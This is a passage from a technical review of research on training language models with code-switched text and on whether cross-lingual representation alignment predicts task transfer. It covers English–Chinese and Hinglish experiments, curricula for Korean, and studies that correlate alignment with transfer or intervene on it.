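The fine-tuning results are better on average, mostly because of a single task. In the English–Chinese models, the average English score rose by 3.1 to 7.1 points, while the change in the Chinese average ranged from −1.1 to +0.6. In the version with a constant rate and no limits on word class, the English score on SIB-200, the topic-classification task, rose from 36.8 to 76.8 per cent, which accounts for about four-fifths of that version's total English gain.

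The baseline score of 36.8 per cent is strangely low, given that the unmixed models of Rooryck and colleagues scored 72.0 on the same English task, with the same design and less English text. With only three seeds, one or two failed fine-tuning runs could have pulled the baseline down this far, and the mixed models may have had no such failures. The Chinese SIB-200 scores are just as erratic, at 40.0 for the baseline and between 29.3 and 51.3 for the mixed models.

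Results on other tasks varied. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, all four mixed versions improved in English, from 46.4 to as much as 56.0 per cent, but declined in Chinese, from 45.8 to between 38.8 and 42.2 per cent.

These results give no evidence that better alignment improves performance. English fine-tuning scores rose in models whose English–Chinese retrieval had halved. Among the English–Dutch models, the version with the smallest retrieval gain had the largest gain in English fine-tuning (2.4 points) and the second-largest in Dutch (4.7). If the SIB-200 baselines are unreliable, these averages are weak evidence about alignment either way.

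### How the two experiments differ

| | Huang and colleagues | Rooryck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages in each model | Two | Three |
| Source of the switches | Dictionary made from subtitles | Large language model |
| Word-level switching | About 10% of all words | 25–45% of content words, in a third of documents |
| Sentence-level switching | None | About half the sentences, in another third |
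| Token vectors averaged | Embedding layer | Layers 6 to 11 |
| Ranking of candidates | Plain cosine | CSLS |
| English–Dutch P@1, unmixed | 13.9 | 78.5 |
| English–Chinese P@1, unmixed | 5.6 | 5.4 |

Retrieval scores can't be compared between the two experiments, even though their English–Chinese baselines are nearly equal. The English–Dutch baselines are 13.9 and 78.5, yet both come from unmixed models of the same design tested on about a thousand candidates. The models with the lower score even had more text per language, since they divided the budget between two languages instead of three. The rise from 13.9 to 30.5 in one experiment therefore can't be compared with the rise from 78.5 to 88.8 in the other. The comparison of mixed and unmixed models within each experiment still holds.

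Much of the difference in scale probably comes from the choice of layer. Both teams average over tokens, but Huang and colleagues say they measured at the embedding layer, which normally means the stored vector for each token before the model has processed any context. Averaging those vectors gives the same result whatever the word order, whereas averages from layers 6 to 11 reflect context. CSLS probably raises scores further, since *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* reports that it matches translated words significantly better than an ordinary nearest-neighbour search.

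The choice of layer could also have hidden some improvement. In the models of Rooryck and colleagues, mixing barely changed the stored vectors and had its largest effect in the early layers above them. The English–Chinese models of Huang and colleagues might therefore be better aligned in their middle layers than their retrieval scores suggest. But the choice of layer is unlikely to have turned a gain into a loss, because mixing improved retrieval at every layer in the other experiment. It also doesn't affect the grammar test, which uses sentence probabilities instead of comparing vectors. The two unmixed baselines scored almost the same on that test, at 76.0 and 75.95 per cent, but the results after mixing differ greatly. Rooryck and colleagues' models trained on shuffled mixed text scored 76.9 per cent.

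The absence of sentence-level switching can't explain the failure either. Rooryck and colleagues also trained models with word-level switching alone, which still retrieved 48.1 per cent of English–Chinese translations. The amount of switching is also a poor explanation. Rooryck and colleagues replaced 25 to 45 per cent of the content words in a third of the documents, or about 8 to 15 per cent of content words overall and a smaller share of all words. That is probably no more than the 10 per cent of all words that Huang and colleagues aimed for.

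The constant-rate models were trained without a separate block of unswitched documents, which might have hurt their Chinese. But the models trained with a declining switching rate did no better, even though half of their data was unswitched.

Having only two languages doesn't seem to explain the failure either. Zeng and colleagues also trained bilingual models on code-switched English and Chinese. Those models predicted ordinary Chinese poorly, but they came close to a model trained entirely on Chinese in tests of Chinese grammar and word meaning. Large language models supplied the translations in that experiment too, so the main remaining difference is how the researchers produced the mixed text.

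### Distance or bad translations

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that English and Chinese differ too much in structure and writing for words to be exchanged easily. They cite the linguist Shana Poplack's 1980 hypothesis that bilingual speakers switch at points where the word order of both languages coincides. English and Dutch have many such points, such as in "the red house" and "het rode huis". Chinese puts a relative clause before its noun, so "the book that I bought" has roughly the order "I bought book", with a linking particle before "book". Replacing words one at a time in such phrases produces sentences that follow the grammar of only one language.

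Their other explanation is noise. The dictionary and the part-of-speech taggers came from little data, and errors may do more harm when the languages have few other links. The researchers suspect that noise and the distance between the languages together caused the failure.

Earlier dictionary experiments suggest that the distance between English and Chinese is unlikely to explain the failure on its own. In Wu and colleagues' encoders, dictionary replacement helped Chinese more than French or Russian. Chinese improved on XNLI, and its score for recognising names rose from 63.6 to 66.8, while the name recognition scores for French and Russian fell. However, Wu and colleagues measured transfer from English training examples, not retrieval, and they used an existing dictionary and program for dividing Chinese into words.

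That program matters because Chinese is written without spaces. Huang and colleagues had no such tool, so they split their Chinese subtitles into single characters before aligning them. The Chinese word for "train" consists of the characters for "fire" and "vehicle", so a dictionary of single characters could replace the first with "fire" and leave the second unchanged. They added a step that recovers words of several characters, which should prevent many such errors, but they don't report how accurate the finished dictionary is. They also accepted Chinese pairs that the software had linked only twice, whereas Dutch pairs needed five occurrences, so more accidental matches could get through. A poor dictionary would also affect Dutch less, because Dutch shares names and many word pieces with English.

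In Rooryck and colleagues' random-word control, English–Chinese retrieval also fell, from 5.4 to 4.2 per cent, compared with the fall from 5.6 to 2.7 per cent. A noisy dictionary is therefore a plausible cause, but it is unproven because nobody has measured how many of the dictionary's translations were wrong.

A poor dictionary may not fully explain the grammar scores. Random foreign words lowered ZhoBLiMP only from 75.95 to 72.48 per cent, whereas the dictionary switches lowered it by 20 points or more, and even a poor dictionary should be better than random words. Part of the gap could be due to other differences between the experiments. The random words affected only a third of the documents, and in Chinese text they were added without replacing the original characters. Still, the size of the drop suggests that something else damaged the Chinese text, possibly a fault in how the program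 split Chinese sentences into words and rejoined them. Huang and colleagues don't raise this possibility. Stray spaces between words, for example, would make all the processed Chinese look different from the Chinese in the tests. That would fit the similarity of the four versions and the lack of recovery in the final phase, but there is no direct evidence for it.

Better dictionaries may not be enough either. Gaber and colleagues used a large language model to translate 11 million Arabic word forms into English. In one experiment, they replaced every Arabic word in the training text with its English entry and kept the Arabic word order. The measure of how well facts carried over between the languages rose from 0.9 to 12.6 per cent, but reached only 3.0 per cent when they shuffled the dictionary so that words received wrong translations. The translations were therefore useful even without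 context. Their unsuccessful code-switching runs used a version of the same dictionary to replace only some of the words, and never scored above 2.2 per cent. They measured shared facts and not retrieval, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that replacing words only occasionally can fail to link distant languages even with a reasonable dictionary.

Poor mixed text is a more likely cause of the failure than the distance between English and Chinese, because fluent switches worked for the same two languages in small models of the same design. The distance probably made the errors more damaging. Two more training runs would help separate the causes. Training on Chinese text passed through the switching program with the replacement rate set to zero would show whether the processing itself does harm. Training the same bilingual models on switches written by a large language model, at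 the same 10 per cent rate, would show how much of the failure comes from the dictionary.

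## Mixed text given to models that are already pretrained

To support one more language, developers usually train an existing model further on new text (continued pretraining) rather than build one from scratch. The existing model already links its languages to some degree, and mixed text could strengthen or damage those links. Developers can instead put mixed text in the prompt, the text a model processes before it answers. This takes less compute because the model's weights don't change.

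### Hindi–English encoders

Many Hindi speakers write online in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, using Latin letters. In "yeh movie bahut achhi hai" ("this movie is very good"), only "movie" is English, but all five words are in Latin letters. Standard Hindi uses the Devanagari script, so "bahut" and its Devanagari spelling become different tokens, and a model has to learn that they represent the same word.

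Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Here Nor There*, measured what continued pretraining on Hinglish does to two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R. For each encoder, they used two versions that others had already trained further, one on Latin-script text and one on both Latin and Devanagari text. They assembled 21,139 sentences, mostly from social media, each in Hinglish, English and Devanagari Hindi. Most of the Hindi came from Google Translate, and a second translation program gave similar results.

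For each test sentence, the model had to pick out the matching version from 11 candidates of similar length, so guessing would score 9 per cent. The retrieval scores below come from the last layer and average the two directions. The final column reports a transfer test, in which the researchers fine-tuned each model to classify sentiment in English and tested it in Hindi. Those scores are macro-F1, which averages over the three sentiment classes and runs from 0 to 1.

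| Model | Further training | English–Hinglish | English–Hindi | Hindi–Hinglish | Sentiment, English to Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | None | 48.8 | 54.3 | 32.7 | 0.46 |
| Hing-mBERT | Latin script | 62.3 | 32.9 | 26.8 | 0.27 |
| Hing-mBERT-Mixed | Both scripts | 64.4 | 51.3 | 49.2 | 0.61 |
| XLM-R | None | 50.6 | 56.6 | 39.4 | 0.63 |
| Hing-RoBERTa | Latin script | 68.5 | 21.3 | 20.3 | 0.25 |
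| Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed | Both scripts | 89.7 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 0.68 |

Training on Latin-script text brought English and Hinglish closer together but pushed English and Hindi apart. Hinglish also moved away from Hindi, even though it is a mix of Hindi and English.

CKA, which measures overall layout, shows the same shift. In mBERT, the English-Hindi score reached about 0.56 in layers 6 to 8. The English-Hinglish score was about 0.52 and the Hindi-Hinglish score about 0.33, and both declined after the early layers. In Hing-mBERT, the English-Hinglish score rose to about 0.78 around layers 4 and 5, while the English-Hindi score fell. The version trained on both scripts reached an English-Hinglish score of about 0.75 at layer 4 and kept much of that similarity in deeper layers.

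### Why closeness to one parent isn't enough

It is tempting to treat Hinglish as a bridge, so that anything that brings it closer to English also brings Hindi closer. The geometry doesn't support this. Suppose a mixed sentence has cosine $a$ with its English version and cosine $b$ with its Hindi version. The cosine between the English and Hindi versions can then be anything in the range

$$ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} .$$

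If $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$, the cosine between the two parents can be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69, so they may be fairly similar or not similar at all. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, the cosine must be at least 0.62. The two languages are therefore guaranteed to be similar only when the mixed text is close to both.

A model's representations of Hinglish can also become similar to its representations of English for shallow reasons. Hinglish and English share an alphabet and often whole words, such as "movie", so a model can match many sentences without connecting any Hindi word to its English translation. Mazumder and colleagues found that all their models gave more weight to the English words in a Hinglish sentence than to the Hindi ones. English representations also predicted Hinglish representations better than Hindi ones did, although English and Hindi together predicted them best.

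### Script and the supposed trade-off

Mazumder and colleagues describe a systematic trade-off in which a model adapted to mixed text loses some English–Hindi alignment. Judging by their last-layer scores, the size of the loss seems to depend mainly on script. When the training text included both scripts, the adapted mBERT lost only 3 points on English–Hindi retrieval, and the adapted XLM-R gained more than 27.

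Averages over all twelve layers are less favourable to the two-script models. English–Hindi retrieval falls from 59.8 to 49.8 per cent in the mBERT version and from 68.4 to 65.8 in the XLM-R version. But the scores in some layers seem wrong. When XLM-R matches English sentences to Hindi ones, it scores 73 per cent at layer 5, exactly 100 at layer 6 and 50 at layer 7. A scoring fault, such as counting ties as correct, is more likely than perfect alignment in a single layer.

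The study also lacks a control that earlier experiments had, a model trained further on the same amount of separate English and Devanagari text. The losses in the Latin-script models may be ordinary forgetting, since their further training included no Devanagari to keep its representations aligned with those of English. The gains in the two-script models may come from the additional Hindi rather than from mixing.

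The losses affected behaviour, whatever their cause. Hing-RoBERTa scored 0.25 on Hindi sentiment, which is worse than random guessing. After fine-tuning on Hindi examples, it scored 0.72 on the same test, slightly better than XLM-R, so it could still learn from Devanagari. But it had lost the ability to apply English training to Hindi.

On hate speech, both Latin-script models scored 0.389 on the Hindi test after fine-tuning on English. A classifier that labels all 457 test sentences as harmless gets the same score. XLM-R scored 0.62 without any Hinglish training.

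Alignment doesn't account for all the differences in transfer. Hing-mBERT-Mixed matched English and Hindi sentences slightly less well than mBERT but transferred sentiment much better, 0.61 against 0.46. It had probably learned more about how people write Hindi on social media, which would help with tweets regardless of how closely the model aligned the two languages.

Mazumder and colleagues largely repaired the damage by training on the three-way translations with an added loss that pulls matching sentences together. In Hing-RoBERTa, English–Hindi retrieval rose from 21.3 to 72.9 per cent, and the Hindi sentiment score rose from 0.25 to 0.62. English–Hinglish retrieval also rose, so a model can bring English closer to both Hindi and Hinglish at the same time.

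More alignment did not always bring more transfer, however. In mBERT, a standard contrastive loss produced far better alignment than their own loss on a combined retrieval score, 86.8 against 51.0. After fine-tuning on English hate speech, the model with the better alignment performed less consistently across the three versions of the test, at 0.56 against 0.61. (The consistency score is the mean macro-F1 minus its standard deviation.)

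### A curriculum for Korean, Japanese and Indonesian

Yoo and colleagues included ordinary text in both languages in their training data, which should protect against that kind of forgetting. Their main experiment adapted Qwen 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on English and Chinese, to Korean. Rooryck and colleagues later applied the same curriculum to models trained from scratch.

Each of the three stages used a billion tokens. In the first, GPT-4o combined pairs of translated sentences into single sentences containing both Korean and English words. In the second, whole sentences alternated between the two languages, each continuing the text rather than repeating the one before. The third used equal amounts of ordinary Korean and English text.

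| Further training of Qwen 2 (7B) | Korean exam questions | Korean culture and language | English exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 44.2 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary Korean and English | 49.8 | 55.1 | 66.7 |
| Curriculum | 54.1 | 64.6 | 67.0 |

Training with the curriculum led to clearly better Korean than training on ordinary text, with about the same loss of English. Its biggest advantage was on questions about Korean culture and language, which get little coverage in English text, so the gain looks more like better Korean than like knowledge carried over from English. The mixed text also came from translated sentence pairs, so its content may have differed from that of the ordinary text. Training on the same pairs without mixing them would have tested whether this difference contributed to the gain.

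The evidence for better alignment comes from the models' answers, not their internal representations. Yoo and colleagues gave the models the same exam questions in both languages and measured the share they answered correctly in both. That share was 41.6 per cent before further training, 44.3 per cent after training on ordinary text and 46.4 per cent after the curriculum.

The share of questions a model answers correctly in both languages rises whenever it gets better at Korean, even if its answers in the two languages are unrelated. Before further training, Qwen 2 answered 68.3 per cent of the questions correctly in English and 61.0 per cent in Korean. If its successes in the two languages were unrelated, it would be right in both for 41.7 per cent of the questions (0.683 × 0.610), which is almost exactly what it scored. The same calculation gives 43.4 per cent after training on ordinary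 text and 44.6 per cent after training on the curriculum.

The curriculum raised agreement beyond chance from about zero to 1.8 points, and ordinary text raised it to 0.9. But most of the improvement in "consistency" reflects higher accuracy in Korean.

### What the order of the stages adds

To separate the effect of mixing from the effect of order, Yoo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen 2 model (1.5 billion parameters) on different combinations of the three kinds of text. They scored translations with COMET, a program trained to predict human judgements of quality.

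| Training text | Korean exam questions | English-to-Korean translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 52.4 |
| Ordinary Korean and English | 29.0 | 55.0 |
| Words switched | 37.8 | 53.8 |
| Sentences switched | 34.7 | 54.7 |
| Words switched, plus ordinary text | 38.6 | 59.2 |
| Sentences switched, plus ordinary text | 37.1 | 58.9 |
| Words and sentences switched | 35.9 | 55.7 |
| All three, random order | 38.5 | 61.2 |
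| All three, curriculum order | 39.1 | 63.8 |

Switching words alone produced nearly all of the improvement on exam questions, where the curriculum order added only 0.6 points over a random order. The curriculum order added more for translation, with gains of 2.6 points into Korean and 3.7 points into English.

These comparisons don't establish that the easy-to-hard order causes the gains, because the curriculum also ends with a billion tokens of ordinary text, which might improve fluency regardless of what came before. Training the stages in reverse, or swapping the two mixed stages and leaving the ordinary text at the end, would separate these explanations, but the only other order Yoo and colleagues tried was the random one.

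The translation gains are also uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists an English-to-Korean score of 60.9, not 55.0, for what appears to be the same model trained on ordinary text. Against that baseline, shuffled mixed text makes almost no difference, and the curriculum adds about 3 points instead of 9.

The benefit extends to other languages and models. On exam questions in the target language, the curriculum beat ordinary text by 4.2 points for Japanese, 7.9 for Indonesian and 10.5 for Korean. The Korean gains were 5.9 points in Google's Gemma 2 and 7.1 in Microsoft's Phi 3.5. The advantage in Korean shrank as the ordinary text increased from one to eight billion tokens, so the method seems most useful when a language has little text. This fits the contrast between scarce Chinese and plentiful German in the pretraining experiments.

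Training on mixed text didn't make the models mix languages more in their answers. When they summarised Korean documents, 3.6 per cent of the summaries contained some switching, the same as after ordinary bilingual training. When they translated into Korean, 2.3 per cent of the translations did, compared with 2.8 per cent after bilingual training.

### Mixing during fine-tuning

Two 2026 studies mix languages later in training, when a model learns to answer questions or solve problems. They measure only the models' outputs, so they provide evidence about transfer between languages but don't test whether the internal representations align.

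Asano, Baek and Yamasaki (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual Transfer*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 on 200,000 multiple-choice questions whose sentences alternated between English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The model's average accuracy on a reading test was 78.1 per cent, compared with 73.5 for a model trained on the same number of unmixed questions. The gain was as large in English (4.9 points) as in the other three languages (4.3 to 4.7), though one would expect a smaller gain in English if the method mainly transferred skills from English to the others.

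The order of the training data may explain part of the gain. The unmixed questions came in blocks, with English first and Chinese last, so if the training program kept that order, the model could have forgotten some of what it learned early on. In a second model, Qwen2-1.5B, mixing raised average accuracy by 0.8 points at most.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, addressed a different problem. Models that reason step by step often do so in English even when the question is in Thai. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on English solutions with 30 per cent of the lines translated. They then rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for using enough of the question's language, and raised the required share of that language from 10 to 95 per cent during training.

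With a gradual change of language, 71.0 per cent of responses to mathematics questions in five languages were both correct and almost entirely in the right language, compared with 48.6 per cent for a method that rewarded the right language from the start. In a model twice the size, the gap was much smaller (77.1 against 74.2 per cent). The gradual change evidently helps a small model keep its reasoning intact, but it could do so whether or not the similarity between the languages' representations changes.

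### Mixed text in the prompt

*Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (Yoo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt, with no training. The prompt contains five example questions, each rewritten in steps from the target language into English, with about 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the words in English. It also includes an instruction to translate the new question gradually in the same way, think in English and then answer.

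Four large models were tested on exam questions. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B, with French, Korean and Yoruba as the target languages. Swahili and Telugu never appeared in the examples.

| Prompt | Target languages | Swahili and Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| Five examples in English | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Five examples in the target language | 72.0 | 38.7 |
| Instruction to translate into English first | 74.5 | 42.0 |
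| Gradual switching, from English to the target language | 75.0 | 45.2 |
| Gradual switching, from the target language to English | 76.8 | 46.0 |

Gradual switching gave the best results, and accuracy on English questions stayed the same. Most of the 8.2-point improvement in the target languages doesn't require mixing, though. Telling the model to translate the question first raised accuracy by 5.9 points, and mixing added the other 2.3. In Swahili and Telugu, where a direct translation is more likely to go wrong, mixing added 4.0 points.

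The small steps seem to help the model translate. It scored 75.1 when going straight from 0 to 50 to 100 per cent English, 76.8 with five steps and 76.9 with seven. The model also writes about 182 tokens before it answers, compared with 5 when it receives only the question, so it has more tokens in which to work out what the question means.

To see how the gradual prompt affected representations, the researchers plotted Qwen3-32B's vectors from every layer along their main directions of variation. They compared Korean questions, the same questions in English, and the Korean questions with the gradual prompt. With the gradual prompt, the vectors for the Korean questions moved towards those for the English ones.

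The plot comes with no distances or retrieval scores, so it cannot show how far the vectors moved at each layer or whether each question moved towards its own translation rather than towards English in general. What the shift means also depends on which words went into each vector. Vectors that included the partly English versions of the question would move towards English simply because they contained English words. A shift in vectors that covered only the original Korean would be more interesting, because it would mean that the examples earlier in the prompt had changed how the model processed Korean.

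### Creating alignment or reaching it

The prompting results do show that a model can have abilities across languages that it doesn't use by default. Qwen3 answered more Korean questions correctly without any change to its weights. It didn't need a stronger model to write the examples, either. GPT-5 wrote them in the main experiment, but when Qwen3 wrote its own, accuracy in the target languages fell only from 76.8 to 76.7 per cent.

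Training on mixed text may therefore work partly by making a model's existing links between languages easier to use. The small models of Rooryck and colleagues partly aligned English and Chinese without any mixed text, which also suggests this. But when a prompt gets a model to translate a Korean question into English first, the model can answer from the English text, and its internal representation of the Korean question may be no closer to English than before.

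Examples in the prompt also have limits. Even with gradual switching, Qwen3 answered 46 per cent of the Swahili and Telugu questions correctly, compared with 89 per cent of the English ones. If a model has learned little of a language, a few examples can't make up for that, but more training probably can.

Researchers could compare the Korean models directly by giving the gradual prompt to both the one trained on ordinary text and the one trained with the curriculum. If the curriculum's advantage disappeared, that would mean the curriculum had mostly made existing links easier to use. If the advantage remained, and the curriculum model also retrieved translations better without examples in its prompt, training had probably built something that a prompt cannot provide.

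## Whether closer representations predict better task transfer

The benchmarks that Rooryck and colleagues used barely tested transfer, so their results couldn't show whether better alignment helps a model do in one language what it learned in another. Other researchers have studied this link directly, either by checking across many languages whether models score better on tasks in the better-aligned ones, or by changing a model's alignment and then measuring transfer.

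Comparative studies usually find a strong relationship between alignment and transfer, but intervention studies find a weaker and less consistent one. This suggests that the two often rise together for some reason other than alignment improving transfer.

### Correlations in encoders

Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, fine-tuned mBERT on tasks in English, Russian or Arabic and tested it in other languages. They compared the CKA similarity between the model's representations of two languages with the accuracy the model lost in moving from one language to the other. The strength of the Spearman correlation was 0.76 for parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure), 0.75 for labelling parts of speech and 0.47 for recognising names.

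Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023) made a larger comparison in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*. They fine-tuned four encoders on English examples: mBERT, a compressed version of it called distilmBERT, and two sizes of XLM-R. They tested each one in Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, with five random seeds, which gave 100 results per task. Their measure of transfer was the relative change from the English score $m_{\text{en}}$ to the target language's score $m_{\text{tgt}}$:

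$$\text{transfer}=\frac{m_{\text{tgt}}-m_{\text{en}}}{m_{\text{en}}}.$$

A model that scores 80 in English and 60 in Arabic gets a transfer score of −0.25. Alignment was measured by retrieving the translations of words in context, with candidates from only the other language (weak alignment) or from both languages (strong alignment). The table gives Spearman correlations between transfer and alignment at the last layer.

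| Task | Weak, before fine-tuning | Strong, before fine-tuning | Strong, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Names | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| XNLI | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

At the second-to-last layer after fine-tuning, the XNLI correlation was higher still, at 0.92 for strong alignment and 0.95 for weak.

The correlations with alignment before fine-tuning rest on about twenty combinations of model and language, not 100, because the seed affects fine-tuning but not the pretrained model. When Gaschi and colleagues compared runs with the same model and language, which differ only in their seed, the correlation no longer seemed to hold. The differences among those runs were small, so this isn't strong evidence against a link, but it means the correlation comes from differences between languages and between models.

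### Correlations in text generators

In *From Neurons to Semantics*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to nine text generators with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Instead of using a model's usual vectors, they recorded 1 for each neuron with a positive activation and 0 for any other. They scored 100 translated sentences with MEXA's formula, which counts mutual closest matches.

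The correlation between languages' alignment scores and their transfer scores, computed within each model and averaged over the nine models, was 0.93 for XNLI and 0.77 for BMLAMA-53, which tests whether a model can apply facts across languages. The overall correlation was 0.85. MEXA computed on ordinary vectors gave correlations of 0.84 and 0.75 on the same two tests, so most of the relationship doesn't depend on measuring alignment from neurons.

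Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, studied transfer through prompting instead of fine-tuning. They put four solved examples in one language into the prompt and then asked a question in another. They tested six models of up to 4 billion parameters on seven tasks, using 18 languages. Performance for a pair of languages correlated much more strongly with their last-layer CKA than with their similarity in syntax, ancestry or sound. The strength of the relationship varied with the task and the model.

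CKA has the same value in both directions, so it can't explain why Thai examples might help with Spanish questions more than Spanish examples help with Thai ones. It also didn't predict whether a model would answer in the right language, as all of those correlations were below 0.3.

Some comparisons show no link between closer representations and better transfer. In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), the correlation between cosine similarity and task scores varies by dataset, layer and model. For LaBSE, a sentence encoder, it was weak and statistically insignificant on a test of common-sense reasoning. The choice of measure may partly explain this, since average cosine similarity also rises when all of a model's vectors point in similar directions.

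### Training data as a common cause

The amount of training text could produce these correlations even if alignment had no effect on transfer. Most models have read far more Spanish than Swahili. More Spanish text makes a model better at Spanish tasks, and it also makes its vectors for Spanish sentences more precise and so easier to match with English ones. Suppose the amount of text has a correlation of 0.95 with alignment and 0.95 with task scores, and that alignment and task scores have no other connection. They will still correlate with each other at

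$$0.95\times 0.95\approx 0.90 .$$

That is about as strong as the correlations that researchers actually report.

Huang, Ye and colleagues attribute the better retrieval of widely used languages to their richer training data. Their alignment scores also correlated more strongly with ordinary multilingual benchmarks (0.96) than with transfer (0.85). The benchmarks test science, general knowledge and reading in each language, without first fine-tuning the model in another language. If alignment mattered mainly because it lets skills cross between languages, the correlation with transfer should be the stronger one. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it is consistent with alignment scores partly measuring how well a model knows each language.

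In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), each model learned a single language from its own text and shared no parameters with the others. Their representations of translated sentences could still be matched, and the match improved as the models got larger and had more training data.

Testing more pairs of languages doesn't remove the problem, because a language that is close to English is usually close to the other languages too. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) compares each language's alignment with English to its average alignment with other languages in Qwen3-14B. The correlation is above 0.8 on most measures and reaches 0.98 on one. A hundred pairs of languages therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent observations would.

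The prompting results of Philippy and colleagues have a related weakness, because they measure how well the model answers in the target language, not how much the examples improve its answers. Philippy and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.93 between how useful a language is as a source of examples and how well the model does when that language is the target, and they conclude that strong targets make weak sources. The way the scores are averaged could account for most of this correlation. A language's score as a source is an average over all the other languages. English is the strongest target, so leaving it out lowers the average, while leaving out the weakest target raises it. If the language of the examples made no difference, the correlation would therefore be exactly −1. The reported figure is close to what we would expect if performance depended almost entirely on how well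 the model knows the target language.

One way to hold the languages constant is to follow a single model through its training. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) examined versions of BLOOM, a text generator trained on 46 languages, saved during training at three model sizes. For each language, the study found the 50 neurons that carried the most information about a grammatical feature, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and then counted how many of these neurons two languages shared. Across language pairs and stages of training, the correlation between this overlap and transfer was 0.57 to 0.72 on XNLI and 0.53 to 0.64 on part-of-speech tagging.

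However, general quality also changes during training. In each of the two smaller models, one saved version had almost no overlap and close to random transfer, but it had also got worse in English. Lost alignment between languages can't explain the decline in English, so something had probably gone wrong with the whole model, causing overlap and transfer to fall together.

### Resetting layers and realigning words

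Interventions avoid this problem because the researcher changes the model and keeps the languages the same. Muller and colleagues replaced the first two layers of mBERT with random values before fine-tuning it on English parsing. The English score fell by only 0.96 points, but the average for other languages fell by 15.77. The model's representations of different languages also became less similar. Resetting the last two layers barely affected English and slightly improved the other languages.

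The lower layers are essential for transfer, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of alignment. Resetting them erases what mBERT had learned about Russian words along with any link between those words and English. Fine-tuning on English can rebuild the English part of what was lost, but not the Russian part.

Gaschi and colleagues instead tried to add alignment during fine-tuning by also training the models to make each word's vector more similar to its translation's than to those of other words. The scores below are averages over the five target languages.

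| Task | distilmBERT | mBERT | XLM-R Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 73.1 → 77.9 | 74.3 → 78.3 | 78.8 → 79.4 |
| Names | 57.4 → 59.6 | 62.2 → 64.8 | 60.4 → 63.0 |
| XNLI | 64.2 → 65.0 | 69.7 → 70.0 | 74.0 → 74.6 |

Realignment raised distilmBERT's part-of-speech tagging accuracy in Arabic from 51.0 to 66.8, above the 65.1 of XLM-R Large, which has more than five times as many parameters. Realignment can evidently help a lot when a small model transfers to a distant language.

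XNLI gained the least from realignment, and none of its gains were significant, even though it had shown the strongest correlation between alignment and transfer. A high correlation was therefore a poor predictor of where realignment would work. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning affects alignment differently depending on the task. Training on English part-of-speech tagging destroyed between 74 and 95 per cent of the last-layer alignment of distilmBERT and mBERT with Arabic, Spanish and Russian, so realignment had a lot to repair. Training on XNLI raised alignment even without realignment.

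The quality of the word pairs also mattered, as it probably did when Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn inserted dictionary translations into Chinese text. Realigning XLM-R Base with dictionary pairs before fine-tuning raised its part-of-speech tagging score from 78.8 to 79.9. With pairs from automatic word-alignment software, it scored 78.6.

### Aligning the middle layers of a text generator

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on five widely used languages and tested them on 25 others. The main task was slot filling, in which the model picks out details such as times and places from a request. The correlation between transfer and the models' retrieval accuracy before fine-tuning was 0.56 for Llama and 0.70 for Qwen.

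Fine-tuning on the task, even in several languages, hardly changed retrieval. Liu and Niehues therefore added an alignment loss and alternated it with the task training. For a sentence $s$ and its translation $t$, with vectors from the model's middle layer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_s,h_t)/\tau)}{\sum_{v\in B}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_s,h_v)/\tau)} .$$

Here $B$ is the batch of sentences, and $\tau$ sets how heavily the closest wrong candidates count. The loss is low when $s$ is much closer to its own translation than to the rest of the batch, so minimising it trains the model to retrieve translations. For slot filling, they aligned English with Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog, and a few hundred sentence pairs were enough for the languages with the least data.

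The table compares models with and without the alignment loss. The retrieval score is an average over languages and layers. F1 combines the share of correct details that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and COMET estimates translation quality.

| Model and task | Retrieval (%) | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, slot filling in 15 new languages | 39.4 → 73.2 | 60.2 → 61.7 (F1) |
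| Qwen 2.5, slot filling in 15 new languages | 20.9 → 20.5 | 53.5 → 55.3 (F1) |
| Llama 3, translation from English into 3 new languages | 55.3 → 84.5 | 79.6 → 80.7 (COMET) |
| Qwen 2.5, translation from English into 3 new languages | 38.8 → 75.6 | 76.9 → 76.9 (COMET) |

The alignment loss usually helped, but the size of the benefit was largely unrelated to the gain in retrieval. Qwen's slot filling improved most, although its retrieval didn't improve. Its translation didn't improve, although retrieval nearly doubled. In Llama, retrieval rose by 34 points and transfer by 1.5. Some of the retrieval sentences also appeared in the translation training data, which may inflate both retrieval gains.

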